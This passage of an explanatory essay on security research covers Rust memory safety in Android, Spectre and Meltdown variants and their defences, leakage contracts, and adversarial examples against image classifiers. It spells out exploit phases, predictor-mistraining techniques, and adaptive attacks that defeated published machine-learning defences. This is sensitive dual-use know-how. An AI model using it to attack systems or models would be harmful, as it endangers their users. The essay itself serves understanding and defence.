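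Monthly totals for 2026 cannot extend the series because they cover every kind of flaw. *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports 25 fixes in October, and *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports 216 in November.

### Is Rust code a thousand times safer?

Vander Stoep makes a stronger claim about Rust itself. The team had found one potential memory vulnerability, an overflow in an image decoder, in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. The ratio is 5,000, which he reports as "more than 1000x".

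The claim rests on one case, but the small count is not its main difficulty. A standard 95% confidence interval for a count of one extends to about 5.6, or 1.1 flaws per million lines, which would still be about 900 times lower than the C and C++ figure. Many flaws in young code also remain undiscovered. If only a third have been found, the ratio drops from 5,000 to about 1,700.

The comparison itself is more questionable because the figure for C and C++ is historical, and Vander Stoep gives no figure for C++ that the same engineers wrote in the same years with modern testing tools. Researchers have also had decades of practice at finding memory errors in C. Even so, the true ratio would be as low as 100 only if Android's Rust contained about 50 such flaws, and the team had found only one. A reduction of at least a hundredfold seems likely to me, but "a thousandfold" is more precise than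 the data allow.

The `unsafe` blocks seem to be much less dangerous than some critics expected. They make up about 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines. If those lines were as error-prone as C, we would expect about 200 vulnerabilities in them alone.

More problems have turned up in Rust code outside Android. Yechan Bae and his colleagues built Rudra, a tool that looks for three common mistakes in unsafe code. According to Georgia Tech, it scanned 43,000 Rust packages and found 264 previously unknown memory-safety bugs, two of them in the standard library. These counts aren't comparable with Android's, because a bug in a package may mean only that another program could misuse the package. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (2024) found errors in 37 libraries, at the points where Rust interacts with code in other languages.

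Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, reports further memory errors in Rust's core and standard libraries, which his team found using AI agents. Some of these errors can affect programs that contain no `unsafe` code of their own. The compiler's guarantee for ordinary Rust code therefore depends on the unsafe code underneath, much as the hardware checks in Multics depended on the compiler copying pointers correctly.

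Android's own near-miss never reached a public release. The safer language had not prevented the buffer overflow, but a mitigation made it impossible to exploit. The memory allocator had placed an inaccessible area after the buffer, so the overflow caused a crash.

Vander Stoep also reports that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes of similar size, and that engineers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many of the developers worked in both languages, but tasks were not assigned to languages at random, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work done in Rust. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that Rust slowed Android down.

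### Old code next to new

Leaving the old code in place means Rust and C++ run in the same program, which can undo the protection of both. Control-flow integrity doesn't prevent an attacker from corrupting a code address in the C++ part, but it checks the address before the C++ code jumps to it. The Rust part has no such check, because the compiler has already ruled out invalid pointers there. If the C++ code passes the corrupted address to Rust, Rust jumps to it. Mergendahl and colleagues demonstrated this attack on programs that had been partly rewritten to make them safer.

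Jacobs and colleagues used their graph to look for protections for C that would avoid the problem. They found 55 minimal combinations that block every attack on a program written only in C, but just four of these still worked alongside Rust. The four prevent a pointer from becoming invalid, whereas most of the others, including SoftBound, act only when the program tries to use an invalid pointer. In the 2013 model, stopping an exploit at either of the first two steps was enough, but in a mixed program an invalid pointer can cross into Rust before anything checks it. Their analysis assumes that the C and Rust code share memory freely, so stronger isolation between them would also help.

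Processor makers have since added the kind of hardware support that Szekeres and colleagues had ruled out. In Arm's version of memory tagging, each 16-byte block of memory has one of 16 tags, and a pointer to the block holds the same tag in bits that the address does not need. The processor compares the two tags whenever the program uses the pointer. When the program frees `note`, the system can retag those bytes, so printing them through the old pointer causes an error.

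Tagging acts at the second step of every exploit and requires little or no rewriting of code, but it does not fully enforce the property. If tags are chosen at random, a stray pointer has a one-in-16 chance of matching. Tagging would also miss the "alexandra" overflow if `name` and `is_admin` shared a 16-byte block. The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Macs get Apple's new memory protection?* (2025) describes Apple's version for iPhones, called Memory Integrity Enforcement. GrapheneOS, an alternative operating system for Google's phones, already used similar protection, and Apple said its own version corrected the shortcomings of earlier designs.

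By October 2026 researchers had bypassed Apple's protection too, and Apple had responded with an update, according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (a phone "jailbreak" removes the maker's restrictions and is unrelated to AI models). One bypass does not show that tagging has failed, but it does show that tagging is a mitigation, since even a difficult exploit is still an exploit.

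Rewriting old code may also be getting easier. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) tested translated programs against known vulnerabilities in the C originals. The translations removed every memory-safety flaw or turned it into an ordinary failure, such as a clean exit. The two vulnerabilities that survived both let an attacker crash the program by exhausting its stack space, which safe Rust does not prevent. Interpreters are only one kind of program, so this is weak evidence about translating an operating system.

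### What the exploits contributed

People did not need an exploit catalogue to learn that a program should stay within its own arrays. Safe languages are older than nearly all of these attacks. Lisp had automatic memory management by about 1960, and Java appeared in 1995, a year before the *Phrack* guide to stack smashing.

As with SQL injection, the exploits did show that the less demanding defences were insufficient. Without code-reuse attacks, non-executable memory might have seemed enough, and randomisation might have seemed enough without information leaks. Szekeres and colleagues recalled that pundits had announced a solution "from time to time", until the next attack proved them wrong. New exploits helped most when they broke a whole type of defence. By 2005 researchers had shown that an attack could succeed without hijacking a jump, yet much of the later work went into new forms of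 code reuse and defences against them. In 2013 Szekeres and colleagues urged researchers to stop concentrating on specific attacks.

The companies that changed languages argued from simpler evidence. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) pointed out that memory errors had made up almost the same share of its recorded vulnerabilities for over a decade, despite better tools and guidance. Google said it made the change in Android because dealing with memory errors was becoming more costly and complex. Both arguments relied on sorting vulnerabilities by cause and counting them over many years, which didn't require finding new ways to exploit them.

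Counting would not have been enough without a practical alternative. In 2013, Szekeres and colleagues were probably right that rewriting billions of lines of code was unrealistic. Rust later gave systems programmers a safe language with the speed and control they needed, and Android's results suggested that programmers could leave most of the old code in place.

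## Speculative execution: Meltdown fixed, Spectre still producing variants

A program written in a safe language still relies on the processor to enforce its checks. When Rust checks whether an array index is in bounds, the programmer assumes that a failed check prevents any read outside the array. In January 2018 researchers published two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that undermined assumptions like this on processors from Intel, AMD and Arm. A processor could briefly read forbidden data, discard the result and still leave a trace from which an attacker could recover the data.

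### Running ahead and leaving traces

A processor can load data from its cache, a small store of recently used memory, in a few clock cycles, but loading it from main memory can take hundreds. To avoid waiting, the processor starts later instructions whose inputs are ready. At each branch, such as an `if`, it predicts which way the program will go and continues along that path. It keeps the results provisional until the earlier instructions have finished. If the prediction was wrong, or an earlier instruction caused an error, it discards them. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) calls instructions whose results are discarded in this way transient.

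The cleanup restores everything a program can read directly, but not the cache. Data that a transient instruction loaded stays in the cache, and a program can detect it by timing how long the same data takes to load again.

The first form of Spectre exploits code like this, where `x` comes from the attacker:

```
if (x < list_length)               /* is x inside the list? */
    y = table[list[x] * 4096];     /* look up a related entry */
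```

Canella and colleagues divide every attack of this family into five phases, which are easy to follow in the example.

1. The attacker prepares the processor, here by supplying valid positions until it predicts that the test will succeed.
2. An instruction triggers the transient execution. The attacker supplies a position beyond the end of the list, and the processor goes ahead before it has finished the test.
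3. Transient instructions read a secret and leave a trace that depends on it. If the byte beyond the list is 83, the processor loads entry 83 × 4096 of the table into the cache.
4. The processor finds its mistake and discards `y`.
5. The attacker reconstructs the secret by timing. Entry 83 × 4096 loads faster than the entries for the other 255 possible bytes.

Meltdown starts with a forbidden read instead of a wrong prediction. The processor bars ordinary programs from reading the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program that tries causes a fault, an error that the processor reports only when the instruction completes. In the meantime, some processors passed the kernel's data to the instructions that followed. An attacker who repeated this byte by byte could copy the kernel's entire memory, which on some systems gives access to everything in the machine's main memory.

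According to *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (Randal, 2023), designers have built processors that run instructions out of order since the 1960s. By the mid-2000s researchers had extracted whole encryption keys by timing caches, and one of them, Percival, had examined the risks of combining shared caches with speculative execution (running ahead on a prediction). Nobody turned that concern into a working attack for over a decade. The 2018 exploits therefore proved, as the Multics break-ins had, that a danger some experts had considered was real.

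### Finding attacks by looking for gaps

New variants soon appeared under names such as Variant 1.1, Variant 3a, Foreshadow and Lazy FP, from which readers could tell little about how the attacks were related. Canella and colleagues sorted them by what causes the transient execution (the first two phases) and ignored how the secret gets out. An attacker can carry the same secret out through the cache or another shared part of the processor, so sorting by that route would have separated attacks with the same cause. Their tree first divides Spectre-type attacks, which are triggered by a wrong prediction, from Meltdown-type attacks, which are triggered by a fault.

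They subdivided the Spectre-type attacks by which of the processor's predictors each attack misuses. For predictors that rely on past branches, they also considered how the attacker trains the predictor. The attacker can do this inside the victim's program or from a separate one, using either the victim's own branch or a different branch that the predictor confuses with it, because some predictors use only part of a branch's address. These two choices give up to four kinds of training for each predictor.

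Published attacks on the predictor in the example above, which handles `if` tests, had used only one kind of training, running the victim's own branch repeatedly with valid inputs. Canella and colleagues tried the other three kinds, and all of them worked on the Intel, AMD and Arm processors they tested. An attacker no longer needed the victim's branch to run beforehand. That matters for Intel's SGX, which protects a program's memory even from the operating system, because an owner can prevent training by repetition by letting the protected program run only once.

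The fourth new Spectre attack exploited the predictor that supplies jump destinations. An attacker could train it by getting the victim to run its own jump repeatedly with valid inputs. Canella and colleagues pointed out that training inside the victim might get around widely deployed defences, which cleared or partitioned the predictor before the victim's code began.

For Meltdown, they went through the types of fault that a processor can raise and found two more that leaked data. One attack bypassed protection keys, which let a program on some Intel server processors lock parts of its own memory. The other attack, which bypassed a hardware instruction for checking array bounds, worked on both Intel and AMD processors. It was the first Meltdown-type leak demonstrated on AMD processors, which had not been vulnerable to the original attack.

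Some places in the tree stayed empty after testing. When a program divided by zero, for example, Intel and AMD processors ran ahead but used zero as the result, so nothing secret leaked. Canella and colleagues acknowledged that some of their experiments might have failed, and at least one negative result was later overturned. They could not train AMD's jump predictor with a look-alike branch, and suspected that they had not worked out which parts of the address it used. *TONTOU*, a 2026 paper by Trujillo and Yan from MIT, recounts that a later attack called Retbleed did exploit collisions between look-alike branches on AMD.

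The classification also corrected a misleading name. "Spectre Variant 1.2" writes to memory that the program may only read. This causes a fault and involves no prediction, so the attack is Meltdown-type and needs a different defence from the one its name suggests.

Canella and colleagues found that most defences, including deployed ones, could not stop every variant, and that some attacks still worked despite patches meant to prevent them. Many of the defences worked only by blocking a route through which data could leak. Browser makers had made the clocks available to scripts less precise, but a script can build a timer in many other ways. Two proposed hardware designs hid transient changes to the cache but left other channels open, such as competition for the processor's arithmetic units.

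Linux developers instead looked for vulnerable pieces of code and protected them individually. In April 2018 their scanning tool reported 736 candidates, many of them false alarms, when only about 15 array accesses had the new protection. By kernel version 5.0, around 120 accesses had it. Developers had also added the protection in 13 places and later removed it, which Canella and colleagues took as a sign of confusion about what needed fixing.

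Their search of the kernel also gives a reason not to overstate the danger. None of the code they classified had the full double lookup in the example above, and most of it could leak little or nothing on its own. At the time, only five academic papers had demonstrated a Spectre-type attack on real software.

### A broken rule and a useful guess

The permission to read a page of memory is a hardware rule. Processors vulnerable to Meltdown did check it, but they passed the data on before acting on the result. The required security property is that no instruction, even a transient one, receives data that the hardware forbids the program to read. The processor can enforce this by substituting a dummy value at the point where it would otherwise forward the data. Transient instructions still run, but they can't leave a trace of the forbidden data because they never receive it.

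AMD's processors already worked this way, and Intel introduced a similar protection with its Whiskey Lake generation. Canella and colleagues reported that Intel processors with this protection also stopped their new attack on protection keys, which suggests that the fix reached beyond the original exploit. But they warned against assuming that the latest processors were immune to every Meltdown-type effect, since each type of fault needs the same care. In 2023, Randal wrote that designers could prevent Meltdown-type leaks with a reasonably small loss of speed, and that Arm had formally proved some of its processors safe from Meltdown.

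Spectre does not break any hardware rule. In the example, the list and the secret byte after it belong to the same program, which is allowed to read both, so stricter permission checks would not help. Only the `if` is there to prevent the read, and the processor runs ahead on a prediction of its result.

A processor that waited for the result of every test would be safe from this attack, but it would lose much of the speed that prediction provides. Canella and colleagues considered that loss "too drastic" for ordinary computers and servers. The processor could instead wait only when the program is handling secrets, but the software would then have to mark which data is secret. Parameterised queries solved a similar problem for databases because the program could already distinguish a visitor's text from its own and needed only a way to send it separately. Ordinary machine code does not mark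 secret data, so a fix for Spectre requires changes to both hardware and software.

### Randal's forecast and the patches since

Randal argued in 2023 that adding mitigations one by one would never catch up with Spectre. An attack can potentially use any predictor for the preparation and any shared part of the processor to leak the secret. Suppose a processor has five predictors and ten shared parts that leak, giving 50 combinations. Securing one shared part removes five combinations, but if the next generation of the processor adds a predictor, that creates nine new ones.

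She concluded that the common mitigations, even combined, protected against only a small subset of variants. She predicted that if manufacturers kept relying on them, each generation of hardware would be slower under its layers of mitigations "and yet still vulnerable to both known and future variants." Researchers had already proposed more comprehensive defences with better performance, but the older ones remained the most popular.

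The history of AMD's defences against attacks on jumps and returns fits her description closely. The table follows the account by Trujillo and Yan.

| Defence | What it does | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Delays each jump whose destination the program looks up | Researchers showed it was insufficient, so AMD adopted retpoline |
| Retpoline | Replaces such jumps with return instructions, which use a different predictor | Retbleed made the jump predictor misdirect the returns |
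| Jmp2ret | Sends all returns through one place and cleans the jump predictor's entry for it | Inception planted false entries in the return predictor |
| Saferet | Also puts a harmless entry into the return predictor just before each return | Interrupt injection contaminated the predictor again after the cleaning |

Newer Intel and AMD processors also separate the kernel's branch predictions from those of ordinary programs. On Intel processors, attackers got around this by manipulating the record of recent branches that the predictor uses. Intel then recommended clearing the record whenever the kernel takes over, and added hardware that isolates it. In 2025 researchers bypassed these measures too, by using some branches inside the kernel to mistrain the predictions for others. Canella and colleagues had identified this kind of mistraining, within the victim's own code, as a likely weakness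 years earlier.

Three more results from 2025 continued the pattern. Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, in *Branch Privilege Injection*, broke the separation on Intel processors by exploiting the short delay before the predictor records a branch. *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* presented two new Spectre variants that depend on how predictors behave when branches compete for space in them. In September, Semiconductor Engineering described VMScape, which let a rented virtual machine on an AMD server read the memory of the program running it, including disk encryption keys.

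The interrupt injection attack in the table, which Trujillo and Yan presented in August 2026, uses a timer to interrupt the kernel after it cleans a predictor but before it uses it. The defences they examined looked different, but most relied on a clean predictor staying clean until its next use. With saferet, the gap between cleaning and use is two instructions long and normally lasts tens of nanoseconds, according to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*. Trujillo and Yan got the interrupt to land in that gap by slowing the processor down at that point.

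Finding a shared assumption like this is more useful than finding another isolated bypass, because it shows engineers what several defences need to guarantee. This finding did not immediately lead to a general fix. The paper suggests cleaning the predictor again after each interrupt, which seems workable on AMD. On Intel it might make the attack more reliable, because the attack benefits when every interrupt leaves the predictor in the same state. Blocking interrupts during the gap would probably slow the system too much.

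AMD released a patch. Intel confirmed the behaviour, but Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) stated that it had not observed a real-world end-to-end attack on its processors and planned no further guidance. The working exploit ran on Zen 2, an older AMD design, and required the attacker to already be able to run a program on the machine. It read about five bytes per second and found the file with the administrator's scrambled password in five of ten attempts. Stacked mitigations have evidently made Spectre attacks slow and difficult, but new variants still work.

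In September, VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) reported a problem that resembles the use of freed memory. Some software, including browsers and the Linux kernel, generates machine code while it runs and later deletes it. The processor may keep its predictions about the deleted code and apply them to new code in the same place. VUSec built two complete exploits against the Linux kernel. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64508* (2026), a July entry, describes a Linux patch that clears the jump predictors before the kernel reuses such memory.

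Cloudflare, which runs many customers' programs on shared machines, also had to reassess the risk of remote Spectre attacks in 2024 and 2025. Cloudflare (2026) describes new attack techniques and the further defences the company added.

*SpecIBT* (2026), which presents a formally verified defence, attributes many of the successful bypasses to implementation mistakes, poor compromises between security and speed, and unclear or overly optimistic assumptions. Better engineering can reduce the mistakes, but clear assumptions require hardware and software designers to agree on what a processor may reveal.

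### Leakage contracts

A processor's manual defines what each instruction computes, but generally not what somebody could learn by timing it. Programmers therefore have to guess what is safe, and a manufacturer can add a feature that leaks secrets without contradicting the manual. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) explains how to fill this gap with a leakage contract, which specifies the information that running each instruction may reveal. One contract might allow every memory access to reveal its address and every multiplication to reveal its second number. Following a program step by step under the contract produces a trace, a list of everything the run may reveal.

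The software must produce the same trace in any two runs that differ only in their secrets. The hardware must ensure that if two runs have the same trace and the processor starts in the same internal state, an attacker's measurements are the same too. Together these give:

> only the secrets differ → same contract trace → same measurements

The programmer is responsible for the first arrow and the processor's designer for the second. If both hold, the attacker's measurements contain no information about the secrets.

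Reineke illustrates the definition with a simple processor that takes one cycle to divide by 0 or 1 and 32 cycles to divide by any other number. Dividing by zero does not stop the program on this processor. Suppose its contract allows a division to reveal only the number being divided. Dividing 0 by 0 and dividing 0 by 42 then have the same trace, but the first takes one cycle and the second takes 32. An attacker can tell them apart, so the processor violates the contract.

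If the contract allows a division to reveal its divisor instead, the processor satisfies it. A programmer may then safely divide a secret number by 7, but not 7 by a secret number. This contract permits more leakage than occurs, because the timing shows only whether the divisor is 0 or 1. A more precise contract would allow only that leak, so software could divide by a secret as long as it was never 0 or 1.

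Before 2018, careful writers of cryptographic software did not let a secret determine a branch, a memory address or an input to an instruction whose timing varies. In the same framework, they were relying on an unwritten contract that only instructions in the program's correct run could leak information. Spectre showed that modern processors did not satisfy this contract, because instructions on a mispredicted path also leave traces. Researchers have since written contracts that specify what instructions on mispredicted paths may leak as well.

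Such a contract is a security property, but always relative to what the attacker can measure. For example, proofs about timing do not cover an attacker who measures electrical power. The hardware also cannot provide security by itself. A program that waits one second for one value of a secret and 100 seconds for another will leak the secret on any processor.

A contract also lets testers define failure without relying on known attacks. The tool Revizor generates programs and pairs of inputs, then looks for pairs that should be indistinguishable under the contract but produce different measurements on a real processor. It can find Spectre and other known leaks automatically, and according to Reineke, an improved version found several new speculative leaks in Intel and AMD processors. Another tool, Scam-V, helped researchers find a vulnerability in Arm's Cortex-A53. Researchers who adapted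 the method to faults and other exceptions found three more vulnerabilities, so new problems have also appeared on the Meltdown side.

Testing covers only some programs and inputs, so a processor that passes may still leak. A proof covers every program but requires access to the processor's design. Researchers have proved that several small open-source processors, such as Ibex, satisfy particular contracts, and they have done the same for a simple processor that runs instructions out of order. Commercial designs are secret, and Reineke thinks they are probably too complex for even their manufacturers to verify with current methods. He suggests that designing a processor around a contract may be easier than verifying a finished one.

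Arm and Intel now offer modes in which selected instructions take the same time whatever data they process. These modes help writers of cryptographic software, but they do not guarantee that speculative execution will cause no timing differences. Researchers can state the property that would exclude Spectre and prove it for small processors, but manufacturers of processors for ordinary computers are still patching one variant after another.

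## Adversarial examples: why most published defences failed

An image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, learns from labelled examples, and its answer is wrong if a person looking at the picture would disagree. Engineers cannot write down an exact rule for when it has failed, though they can for a database, a C program or a processor. Researchers who wanted to protect classifiers therefore had to replace human judgement with something they could measure, and most of the defences they published over the next decade failed even by that simpler standard.

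### A small change and a large error

Some programs that scan PDF files for malware use machine learning, and a criminal can alter a malicious file until the scanner accepts it. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, describes a method for doing this. The method finds the small change that would lower the scanner's malware score fastest, makes it and repeats, staying within a set distance of the original file. This limit reflects how much effort or loss the attacker can accept. A spammer, for example, can change only so many words before the message loses its meaning.

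The same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported a similar weakness in image-recognition networks and introduced the name "adversarial examples". They could make every network they studied mislabel a picture by changing it in ways people hardly noticed. One network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly after random noise had made them almost unreadable, but it classified none correctly after adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large. Many of the altered pictures also fooled other networks, including some trained on different pictures.

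Researchers soon settled on a standard version of the problem. Let *x* be an image, written as a list of brightness values, *y* its correct label and δ a change to the image. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker's problem is:

> maximise L(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every brightness value i

The usual test pictures come from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, such as trucks and aeroplanes. Brightness values run from 0 to 255, and an attacker may usually change each one by at most ε = 8, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Attackers normally search for effective changes using the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss.

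Such small changes can matter because they add up. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of a photograph's 3,072 brightness values by a weight and adds the results. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the weights have an average size of 0.1, changing one value from 0 to 1 typically shifts the total by 0.1. Changing every value by 8/255, each in the worst direction, shifts it by more than 9. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, pointed out that simple linear models also have this weakness, which people had often attributed to deep networks.

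The limit of 8 levels is only a stand-in for "looks the same to a person". Sliding a photograph one pixel to the left changes many brightness values by far more than 8, yet nobody would notice. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used this kind of limit to capture visual similarity and left fuller measures for later work. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes withstanding attacks within the limit as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A model that does so may still fail on the shifted photograph.

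### Three re-evaluations

By 2017 many researchers had given up on labelling adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors under three threat models, or sets of assumptions about what an attacker knows, can do and wants. One attacker did not know the detector existed, another knew how it was trained but not the parameter values it had learned, and a third knew everything about it.

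Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers believed, even against the attacker who did not know about them. Against the fully informed attacker, five gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. One of the detectors that failed was a network with an extra category for adversarial images, which caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker ignored that category. When Carlini and Wagner took the category into account, every attack succeeded, with changes to the images only 10% larger than before.

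Another detector switched off random parts of the network and flagged images whose labels kept changing. It still caught 60% of the altered images from the first attack Carlini and Wagner designed for it. They realised that they had given their search for altered images an unsuitable goal, and with a better one, 98% of attacks on handwritten digits succeeded. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a fairly good defence. They recommended that anyone proposing a detector show that it withstands an attacker who knows how it works, and this became the standard demand for an adaptive attack.

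Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, then examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network but offered no mathematical proof. Seven worked by spoiling the gradient. Some included a step such as rounding, which has no useful gradient. Others added randomness, so a gradient calculated on one run was misleading on the next, or passed the image through so many stages that the gradient almost vanished. Images that would fool the network still existed, but the usual way of finding them no longer worked. Athalye and colleagues replaced the missing gradients with approximations or averaged over the randomness, and defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

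By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive attack by its own developers, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested whether this had made defences reliable in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. Most gave no protection at all. The attacks used only well-known tools and were simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers. All but one of the defence teams acknowledged that the new attacks worked.

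The table shows five defences on CIFAR-10 at a limit of about 8 levels. Adversarial training means training a network on attacked images.

| Defence | What it does | Reported accuracy under attack | After re-evaluation | Re-evaluated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
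| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more typical ones first | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Keeps only the strongest signals in each layer | 50% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 50% | 32% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Adversarial training alone | Trains on attacked images | 46% | 47% | Athalye and colleagues |

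Three of the defences in the table added a component to adversarial training and ended up weaker than adversarial training alone. This is probably because the extra component also weakened the attack used in training, so the network learned to resist only a weak attack.

Across the three papers, 30 of 32 defences lost some or all of their claimed protection, and the two exceptions were forms of adversarial training. Only the nine from ICLR come close to a fair sample, since they include every accepted paper of their kind. The other 23 were chosen by topic or for variety. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty published defences that later work showed were ineffective. But when they searched for defences on which to test AI agents, they found 1,652 papers that might propose one. They narrowed these to 211 clearly different defences with public code,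 and could run the code from only 46 papers. Most published defences have therefore probably never been independently tested.

### Why the developers believed their results

When a gradient attack fails, there may be no adversarial example within the perturbation limit, or there may be one that the attack cannot find. The measured accuracy is the same in both cases. Many developers saw high accuracy against the attacks they tried and assumed the first explanation.

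Some defences also relied on features of existing attacks that not all adversarial examples share. One detector looked for images that reacted unusually to random noise, and its developers reported that it caught 71% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues searched for altered images whose internal scores resembled those of an ordinary picture from another category, and the detector caught none of them. Carlini and Wagner had found a similar flaw in a detector that looked for atypical images. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images were more typical than the originals by the detector's own measure.

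Complicated defences were also hard for their own developers to attack. One group, whose defence randomly resized and padded images, dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried it out and reduced the defended model's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

Even a careful evaluation could fail. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected one defence, a set of ten detectors, one for each category, to withstand attack. Its developers had tested it with a sensible attack, but that attack wasted part of the limited change it could make to the input on fooling several detectors when fooling one was enough. An attack with a better goal cut the accuracy of one version of the defence from 55% to 37%.

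Published results sometimes showed signs that a defence had been poorly tested. With thermometer encoding, images prepared to fool a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, but the developers' direct attack reduced it only to 80%. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so the direct attack had to be faulty. Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs and noted that they might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reported that researchers had nevertheless begun to treat checking for these signs as a sufficient test. The list had become a blocklist of known evaluation mistakes, so it could miss new ones.

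Like address randomisation, spoiling the gradient only hides information that an attacker needs. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), by Warren He and colleagues, found that the combinations of weak defences it tested were not significantly stronger than the individual defences.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training lasted because it changes the network itself and leaves the gradient usable. Mądry and colleagues stated its goal as two nested problems:

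> choose the network's weights to minimise the average, over all images, of the largest L(x + δ, y) that any allowed δ can produce

The attacker solves the inner problem, and whoever trains the network solves the outer one. In practice, the training program searches for the most damaging allowed change to each image in a batch, then adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the altered images. It repeats this for each batch.

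If the loss is small for the worst allowed change, no allowed change can fool the network. But the search for that change is only approximate, so it could miss weaknesses. To see how likely that was, Mądry and colleagues attacked several images from 100,000 random starting points each. The searches ended at different altered images, but their losses were very similar, with none much higher than the rest. This suggests that the search finds changes close to the worst, though rare exceptions are still possible.

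The best network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy under attack, and the one for CIFAR-10 kept 46%. Mądry and colleagues concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach" and invited others to attack both networks. The CIFAR-10 figure held up when Athalye and colleagues tested it, but that network still mislabels more than half of the images under attack. Athalye and colleagues also noted that this kind of training gives only limited protection when the limit on the attacker's changes to an image uses a different measure of size from the one used in training.

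### A guarantee from noisy copies

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) offered a guarantee that does not depend on which attack is used. Randomised smoothing makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, has an ordinary classifier label them all and outputs the most common label. If that label leads by a large enough margin, a formula gives a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the original picture can alter the result.

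The distance here is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. If σ is the strength of the noise, p_A the probability of the winning label and p_B that of the runner-up, the radius is:

> R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64.

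The noisy copies form a cloud around the picture, and an attacker who alters the picture moves the whole cloud towards regions where the classifier may answer "dog". Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case among all classifiers that label 90% of the original copies "cat". In that case, if the attacker moves the picture by 0.32, the classifier still labels about 74% of the copies "cat". At 0.64 the vote is tied, and beyond that the answer may change. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote alone.

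Smoothing was the first method to give such guarantees on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. One version labelled 67% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and it gave the right label with a certified radius of at least 0.5 for 49% of all test pictures. Another version, with stronger noise, certified 12% at a radius of 3 but labelled only 44% of ordinary pictures correctly. Certifying one picture took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds.

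Smoothing is a structural fix within the certified radius, but it enforces a much narrower property than people want. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 brightness values. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over all of them, changes each value by about a third of one brightness level, far less than the 8 levels in the CIFAR-10 test. A rotated or shifted picture can easily fall outside the radius.

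The certificate guarantees that the label stays the same, even if that label is wrong. It is also computed from a random sample, so in these experiments each certificate had up to a 0.1% chance of being false. An attacker who can't change the winning label may still be able to make the vote close enough that the system declines to answer.

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions to regions of other shapes, along with negative results about what smoothing can achieve. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note that a significant gap remains between what certificates can guarantee and the failures that attacks can find. A network's true robustness is somewhere between the two.

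### From 46% to about 74%

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests all its models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models, published between 2018 and 2024, on its CIFAR-10 list at the 8-level limit. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' network classified 46% of images correctly under attack. Wang and colleagues reached about 71% in 2023, and Bartoldson and colleagues about 74% in 2024. The best network's error rate under attack has therefore fallen from 54% to about 26%. AutoAttack is a harder test than the one used in 2017, so these figures if anything understate the gain.

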